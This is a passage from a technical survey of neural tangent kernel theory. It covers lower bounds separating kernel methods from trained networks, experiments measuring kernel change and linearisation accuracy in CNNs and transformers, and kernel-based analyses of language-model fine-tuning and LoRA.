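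Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, show that fixed features can have trouble with even a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), with Gaussian inputs. A linear example conveys the idea. In d-dimensional space, d/2 random directions span a subspace of only half the dimension, so on average half of the squared length of a given vector w lies outside it. No combination of these directions can reproduce w·x, although gradient descent on w learns it easily.

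Yehudai and Shamir prove an exponential lower bound for approximating a ReLU neuron with weights of norm d³ and a suitable bias. To bring the mean squared error below 1/50, the number of features times the largest output weight must be at least e^(cd)/(200d⁴) for some constant c > 0. The features can be random networks or kernel functions at the training inputs, as long as the choice of features does not depend on the neuron. The proof adds up ReLU neurons to form a rapidly oscillating wave, which is almost uncorrelated with any given function when the wave's direction is random.

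An error of 1/50 is very small relative to the outputs of such a neuron, which are very large. Dividing everything by d³ gives an equivalent statement about a neuron with weights of norm 1 and an error of 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 10. The theorem therefore rules out learning a neuron to very high accuracy with fixed features, but not learning it roughly.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, give the most complete account of what a kernel method learns from a given number of examples, N. They assume that the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and that rotating both of the kernel's inputs together does not change its value. If N lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, no such method can fit more than the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. With d = 100 and 100,000 examples,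 it learns at most the quadratic part. As with parities, the reason is that there are of order d^ℓ independent polynomials of degree ℓ, the kernel weights them all equally, and it needs about one example for each.

### When the target suits the kernel

These separations do not show that networks beat kernels in general, because the gap depends on the target. Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel method, reaches the limit they derive, so it does learn the degree-ℓ part. For a linear target it needs only slightly more than d examples, and no method can determine d unknown coefficients from many fewer. Yehudai and Shamir likewise prove that networks can learn polynomials of bounded degree with what are essentially fixed random features. (The number of neurons in that theorem is again far from practical, at about 10¹⁰⁰ for a quadratic in ten variables.)

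The separations also assume that we choose the kernel without knowing which coordinates or directions matter. If we knew that XOR depended on x₁ and x₂, we could choose the kernel x₁x₂x₁′x₂′, which would learn it from a single example. When nothing in the data reveals the relevant coordinates, as with a parity of many coordinates on uniform inputs, gradient descent gains little from the network's ability to change its features.

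When the target depends on a single direction, the network's advantage over kernel methods can depend on which polynomial is being learned. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial of degree p in z = b·x, with b an unknown unit vector. According to Chen and colleagues, kernel methods need of order dᵖ examples. For a two-layer network that learns b during training, their bound Γ becomes small once N is well above d^(s/2+2). Here s is the lowest degree that appears when we write the target as a sum of Hermite polynomials in z, which are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs. The Hermite expansion of z³ has a linear part, so s = 1, and the network's requirement is d^2.5 compared with d³ for the kernel. Subtracting the linear part leaves z³ − 3z, for which s = 3. The network's requirement then rises to d^3.5, and by this comparison it has no advantage.

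## Measurements of kernels and test accuracy in trained networks

Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary networks leave the kernel regime on ordinary data. Theorists chose targets such as parities to separate networks from kernel methods, so results on those targets do not settle the question. The convergence theorems do not settle it either, because the widths they require, such as the 10¹⁵ neurons that Zhu computed for 16 examples, are sufficient but not necessary. A much narrower network might still keep a nearly constant kernel.

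Researchers have measured how much K changes during training, how closely a network follows its linearisation, and how its test accuracy compares with that of its kernels.

### What each measurement can show

If the kernel changes a lot during training, the fixed-kernel assumption fails for that run, but the one-step bound is unaffected because it needs only the current kernel and a limit on the curvature along the step. For example, when the two-parameter network x₁x₂ is trained to a target of 1 with both parameters starting at 0.1, the kernel x₁² + x₂² grows from 0.02 to 1.62 by the time both parameters reach 0.9. With η = 0.1, the parameter-space bound recomputed at that point guarantees that the next step lowers the loss by at least 0.0053, and the actual fall is 0.0054. Using the initial kernel instead would give a predicted fall of 0.00007. But we learn the later kernel only by training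 the network, so the recomputed bound does not predict the run in advance.

If the real and linearised networks give nearly the same outputs during a training run, the fixed-kernel formulas describe that run. The agreement may not hold with larger steps or longer training.

Test accuracy is less direct evidence of whether a network trained like a kernel method. Experimenters measure a kernel's accuracy by fitting a linear model whose features are the network's parameter gradients. A clear gap between the kernel's accuracy and the network's shows that they learned different functions, but equal accuracy does not show that the network trained like a kernel method, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

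### How far the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared kernel matrices from different times using the distance

1 − tr(KK′)/(‖K‖‖K′‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slow, roughly constant speed. Their usual schedule cut the learning rate late in training, which could have slowed the kernel by itself, but a run with a constant learning rate gave the same pattern.

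The early phase also determined where training ended up. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies on different random batches. When they copied the network very early, the error was high along the straight line between the copies' final weights. This barrier disappeared for copies made after the first few epochs, at about the time the kernel began to change more slowly.

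The kernel distance misses some properties that the one-step bound depends on. The distance between K and 2K is zero, but doubling K halves the largest safe step size for a fixed kernel. The distance also changes very little when small eigenvalues change. The earlier matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] is only 0.006 from the matrix whose entries all equal 1, although λmin is 0.2 for the first and zero for the second.

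In their 2026 paper on attention, Zhang and colleagues found a similar early change in a vision transformer, whose kernel they tracked on ten training points for 800 epochs. The kernel's difference from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and the matrix looked almost the same from epoch 219 onwards. This is evidence against a kernel that stays fixed from initialisation, but weaker evidence that the kernel later settles. Ten points cannot reveal the small eigenvalues of the full training set's kernel. If the reference kernel came from late in the run, as in their 2024 experiment, the difference had to approach zero anyway.

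The direction of the movement matters as well as its size. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies how well the kernel lines up with the labels. A common measure of this is

yᵀKy/(‖y‖²‖K‖),

which is high when the labels lie along the leading eigenvectors. For the earlier 2 × 2 matrix it is 0.99 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.11 for (1, −1). In the experiments of *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, networks that started from the same weights and reached roughly the same loss ended with higher alignment if they had used a larger learning rate. Alignment usually rose fastest while the sharpness was falling, which happens repeatedly when large steps make the parameters oscillate. According to the full-spectrum formula, a network with higher alignment should fit its labels faster.

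### How closely the linearised network follows the real one

Lee and colleagues (2019) reported the results most favourable to the kernel account. They trained a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The linearised network predicted the training loss, test loss and even the paths of individual weights well. They also trained a wide ResNet with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using momentum and batches of eight. Its loss and accuracy curves stayed close to those of its linearisation.

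The learning rates were small enough to approximate gradient flow. The linearisation error was smaller for wider networks but increased with the number of training examples. The network's own initial kernel gave more accurate predictions than the infinite-width kernel, because training moved the kernel less than random initialisation had moved it away from the infinite-width kernel.

A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found a case where linearisation failed. Their network had eight convolutional layers of 512 channels, followed by global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image. After more than 10 million steps, the linearised version still classified fewer than 90% of the training images correctly and reached a test accuracy of about 70%. Both the real network and the infinite-width kernel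 did better.

The cause was the kernel's condition number λmax/λmin, which pooling increases at initialisation by a factor equal to the number of pixels (1,024 for CIFAR-10). The one-step bound predicts slow training when the condition number is large. The linearised network trained slowly, as predicted, but the real network did not, so its initial kernel cannot describe how it trained.

Real and linearised networks differ even when the steps are small. Fort and colleagues trained a network normally for some epochs, then continued with either the linearised network or the real one at a very low learning rate. When they switched in the first few epochs, the real network reached a lower error. Each small step follows the kernel closely, but the kernel's changes accumulate over many steps.

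Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested the assumptions of a convergence theorem directly. The theorem concerns natural gradient descent, which corrects each step so that the error shrinks equally fast along every eigenvector of K. It requires λmin to be positive at the start and the Jacobian to satisfy

‖J − J₀‖ ≤ √λmin/6

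throughout a ball of radius 3‖r₀‖/√λmin, where J₀ is the initial Jacobian and r₀ the initial residual. The Jacobian condition guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue keeps at least 25/36, or 69%, of its initial value.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 synthetic examples, λmin rose sharply at a width of about 500. But the Jacobian condition failed at every width tested, up to 10 million. The theoretical bound on the Jacobian's change shrinks only as width^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times the width. For a ten-layer wide ResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large to meet the condition, and more data made it worse.

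These failures show that the theorem does not cover the networks, but training could still succeed. Wenger and colleagues measured the Jacobian at random points on the surface of the ball, and the training path may stay much closer to the centre.

They also measured how far the weights moved when networks learned several tasks in turn. The movement relative to the initial weights approached zero in two-layer networks as the width grew, but it remained large in wide ResNets trained to high accuracy, even at widths beyond those used in practice.

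### Test accuracy against the initial kernel

Lee and colleagues (2020) compared networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. They first trained the networks with small steps and no regularisation. In this setting, the kernels were more accurate than fully connected networks and convolutional networks without pooling, but less accurate than convolutional networks with pooling.

Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed their gap with the kernel, so the gap came mainly from random variation between initialisations. Combining two common training methods, weight decay and early stopping, raised the accuracy of convolutional networks without pooling by 10% to 15%, enough to overtake the kernels.

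Lee and colleagues also tested Σ, the covariance of the initial outputs, which is the kernel that results from training only the last layer. It was often more accurate than the tangent kernel. With their best methods, Σ reached 84.8% for the pooled architecture and the tangent kernel reached 83.7%. Without pooling, Σ reached 73.2% and the tangent kernel 70.5%. In the infinite-width limit, then, training the lower layers did not improve accuracy.

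They also found that with about 10,000 examples, the smallest eigenvalues for pooled networks can't be distinguished from the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. This makes a bound that depends on λmin hard to evaluate.

Which model has the lower test error can depend on the size of the dataset. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how test error falls as the training set grows. They used a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images. They trained the network and both kernels with the same optimiser and settings, at learning rates low enough that the kernels would not diverge. In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples.

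| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network's initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage over the kernels at widths of 16 and 1,024, with exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, still above the kernels' exponents. On a fixed set of 4,000 images, the error first fell as the network grew wider, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel as further widening brought the network closer to the kernel regime.

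Whether a trained network outperforms its linear approximation depends on the task. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard report in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) that networks do worse than their linear approximations on some tasks. On these tasks the networks overfit, mostly because their kernels changed during training. The paper also reports that the linear approximation can rank some tasks by how hard they are for the network, even when its accuracy differs greatly from the network's.

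### The kernel after training

If a network outperforms its initial kernel because the kernel improves during training, a kernel taken from later in training should give lower test error. Fort and colleagues tested this by linearising their networks at different times. When they linearised after three or four epochs of normal training, the test error was at most a third of what they got by linearising at initialisation. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs was enough to match the test error of full training.

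Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel from the end of training, fitted to the same examples, was about as accurate as the network itself, so the change in the kernel can account for the network's advantage in their experiments. But no single learned kernel was enough for all dataset sizes. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images, when fitted to training sets of different sizes, gave exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The kernels kept improving as the networks they came from were trained on more images, up to about a million.

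They also dispute that learning in the kernel slows down after a few epochs. For about the first half epoch, the network and its initial kernel had similar test errors, and the kernel's quality hardly changed. After that, the test error of the current kernel fell as a power law in training time until the training error was below 5%.

The two results are compatible. If a kernel's error halves between epochs 1 and 4, and again between epochs 4 and 16, the improvement seems to slow abruptly on ordinary axes but has a constant rate on logarithmic axes. The data do not show one moment after which the kernel is good enough to freeze.

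### Why width alone does not decide

These experiments mostly used NTK scaling, which leads to a fixed kernel as the width goes to infinity, while other choices of scale and learning rate do not. With NTK scaling, the one-hidden-layer network from the background section divides the sum over its m neurons by √m. Each weight therefore moves by only about 1/√m, or 0.01 for m = 10,000, so the neurons, and therefore the features, hardly change.

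If we divide the sum by m instead of √m, as in the mean-field scaling of the transformer theorems, and multiply the learning rate by m to compensate, the kernel is m times smaller but ηK is unchanged, so the output initially moves at the same speed. But if the input is 1 and the activation's slope is about 1, each weight now has to move by 1 to change the output by 1, because each of the 10,000 neurons contributes only 1/10,000 of the change. This is as large as a typical initial weight, so the neurons respond differently to their inputs after training, however wide the network is. The part of the output change that the linearisation misses also no longer shrinks with width.

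Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to deep networks with the maximal-update parametrisation. It sets each layer's initial scale and learning rate so that training still changes the features in every layer as the width grows, while the outputs stay bounded. Whether a very wide network is in the kernel regime therefore depends on how it is scaled. The decline that Vyas and colleagues saw at large widths is specific to a scaling whose limit is a kernel method. Wenger and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to NTK scaling.

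Under NTK scaling, the width needed for the kernel approximation to work still depends on the data and the training method. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that more complex datasets needed much wider networks. Standard training techniques also took a network with 5,000 hidden units out of the kernel regime.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning is the most favourable case for a fixed kernel. The earlier condition for keeping λmin positive allows more curvature when the initial residual is small, as it is for a pretrained model that already nearly solves the task. Fine-tuning datasets are also often small.

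Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) turned this intuition into a theorem and tested it in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The theorem covers prompts that turn the task into filling in a missing word, which the pretrained model can already do. To classify a film review, for example, one might add "It was" and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". If the pretrained model's output gradient on the task goes to zero as the model's width grows, fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit.

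They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts masked words, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, repeating each with five random training sets. To count as kernel behaviour, a run had to pass three tests:

- the kernel method reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score;
- the linearised model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning;
- the entries of the kernel changed by less than 2 on average, relative to their size.

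The kernel method passed the first test consistently on 12 tasks, and eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Initial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| CR (sentiment) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
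| SNLI (the same) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and their limit on kernel change is loose. If every kernel entry doubled, the relative change would be 1 and the run would pass, although the safe step size would have halved. A run can therefore be classed as showing "kernel behaviour" even if its kernel changes substantially.

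Without a prompt, the kernel method fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points. Malladi and colleagues suggest that poor prompts also explain the failures. Their TREC prompt was just a colon, and their MNLI and SNLI prompts could produce ungrammatical sentences.

Closeness to a solution does not explain every case. The kernel method did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, even though the pretrained model was already much better than chance on them. It did well on QNLI and RTE, two other sentence-pair tasks, where the pretrained model was near chance. Matching accuracy is also weak evidence that training follows the linearised model. On the news-classification task AG News, the kernel method matched the accuracy of fine-tuning, but runs with the Adam optimiser did not follow the linearised model. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the larger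 learning rate that had given the best accuracy.

They also extended the analysis to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each frozen weight matrix. One thin matrix starts random and the other at zero, so the initial gradients are random projections of the full model's gradients. When the projection dimension is large enough, random projections approximately preserve inner products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel, LoRA does too.

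Later work tries to guarantee the kernel regime or use it. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that in wide enough networks, including transformer decoders, the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes the role of linearisation in task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. In a linear model, adding the weight changes also adds their effects on the output, so the result is predictable.

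Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep the model near its starting point with the penalty ½ρ‖θ − θ₀‖², the same one that keeps the kernel stable under cross-entropy. For squared loss they prove that the parameters move by at most

2C‖r₀‖(1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ,

where C is the Lipschitz constant of the outputs near the start. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. With ρ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller at t = 100 and hardly grows afterwards.

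Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised outputs is less useful, because it keeps growing with training time and is positive even for a model that is exactly linear. In their experiments with LoRA, the eigenvalues of the initial kernel correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning, so the kernel may help to choose which layers to train. They also note that too strong a penalty holds the model so close to its pretrained weights that fine-tuning performance suffers.
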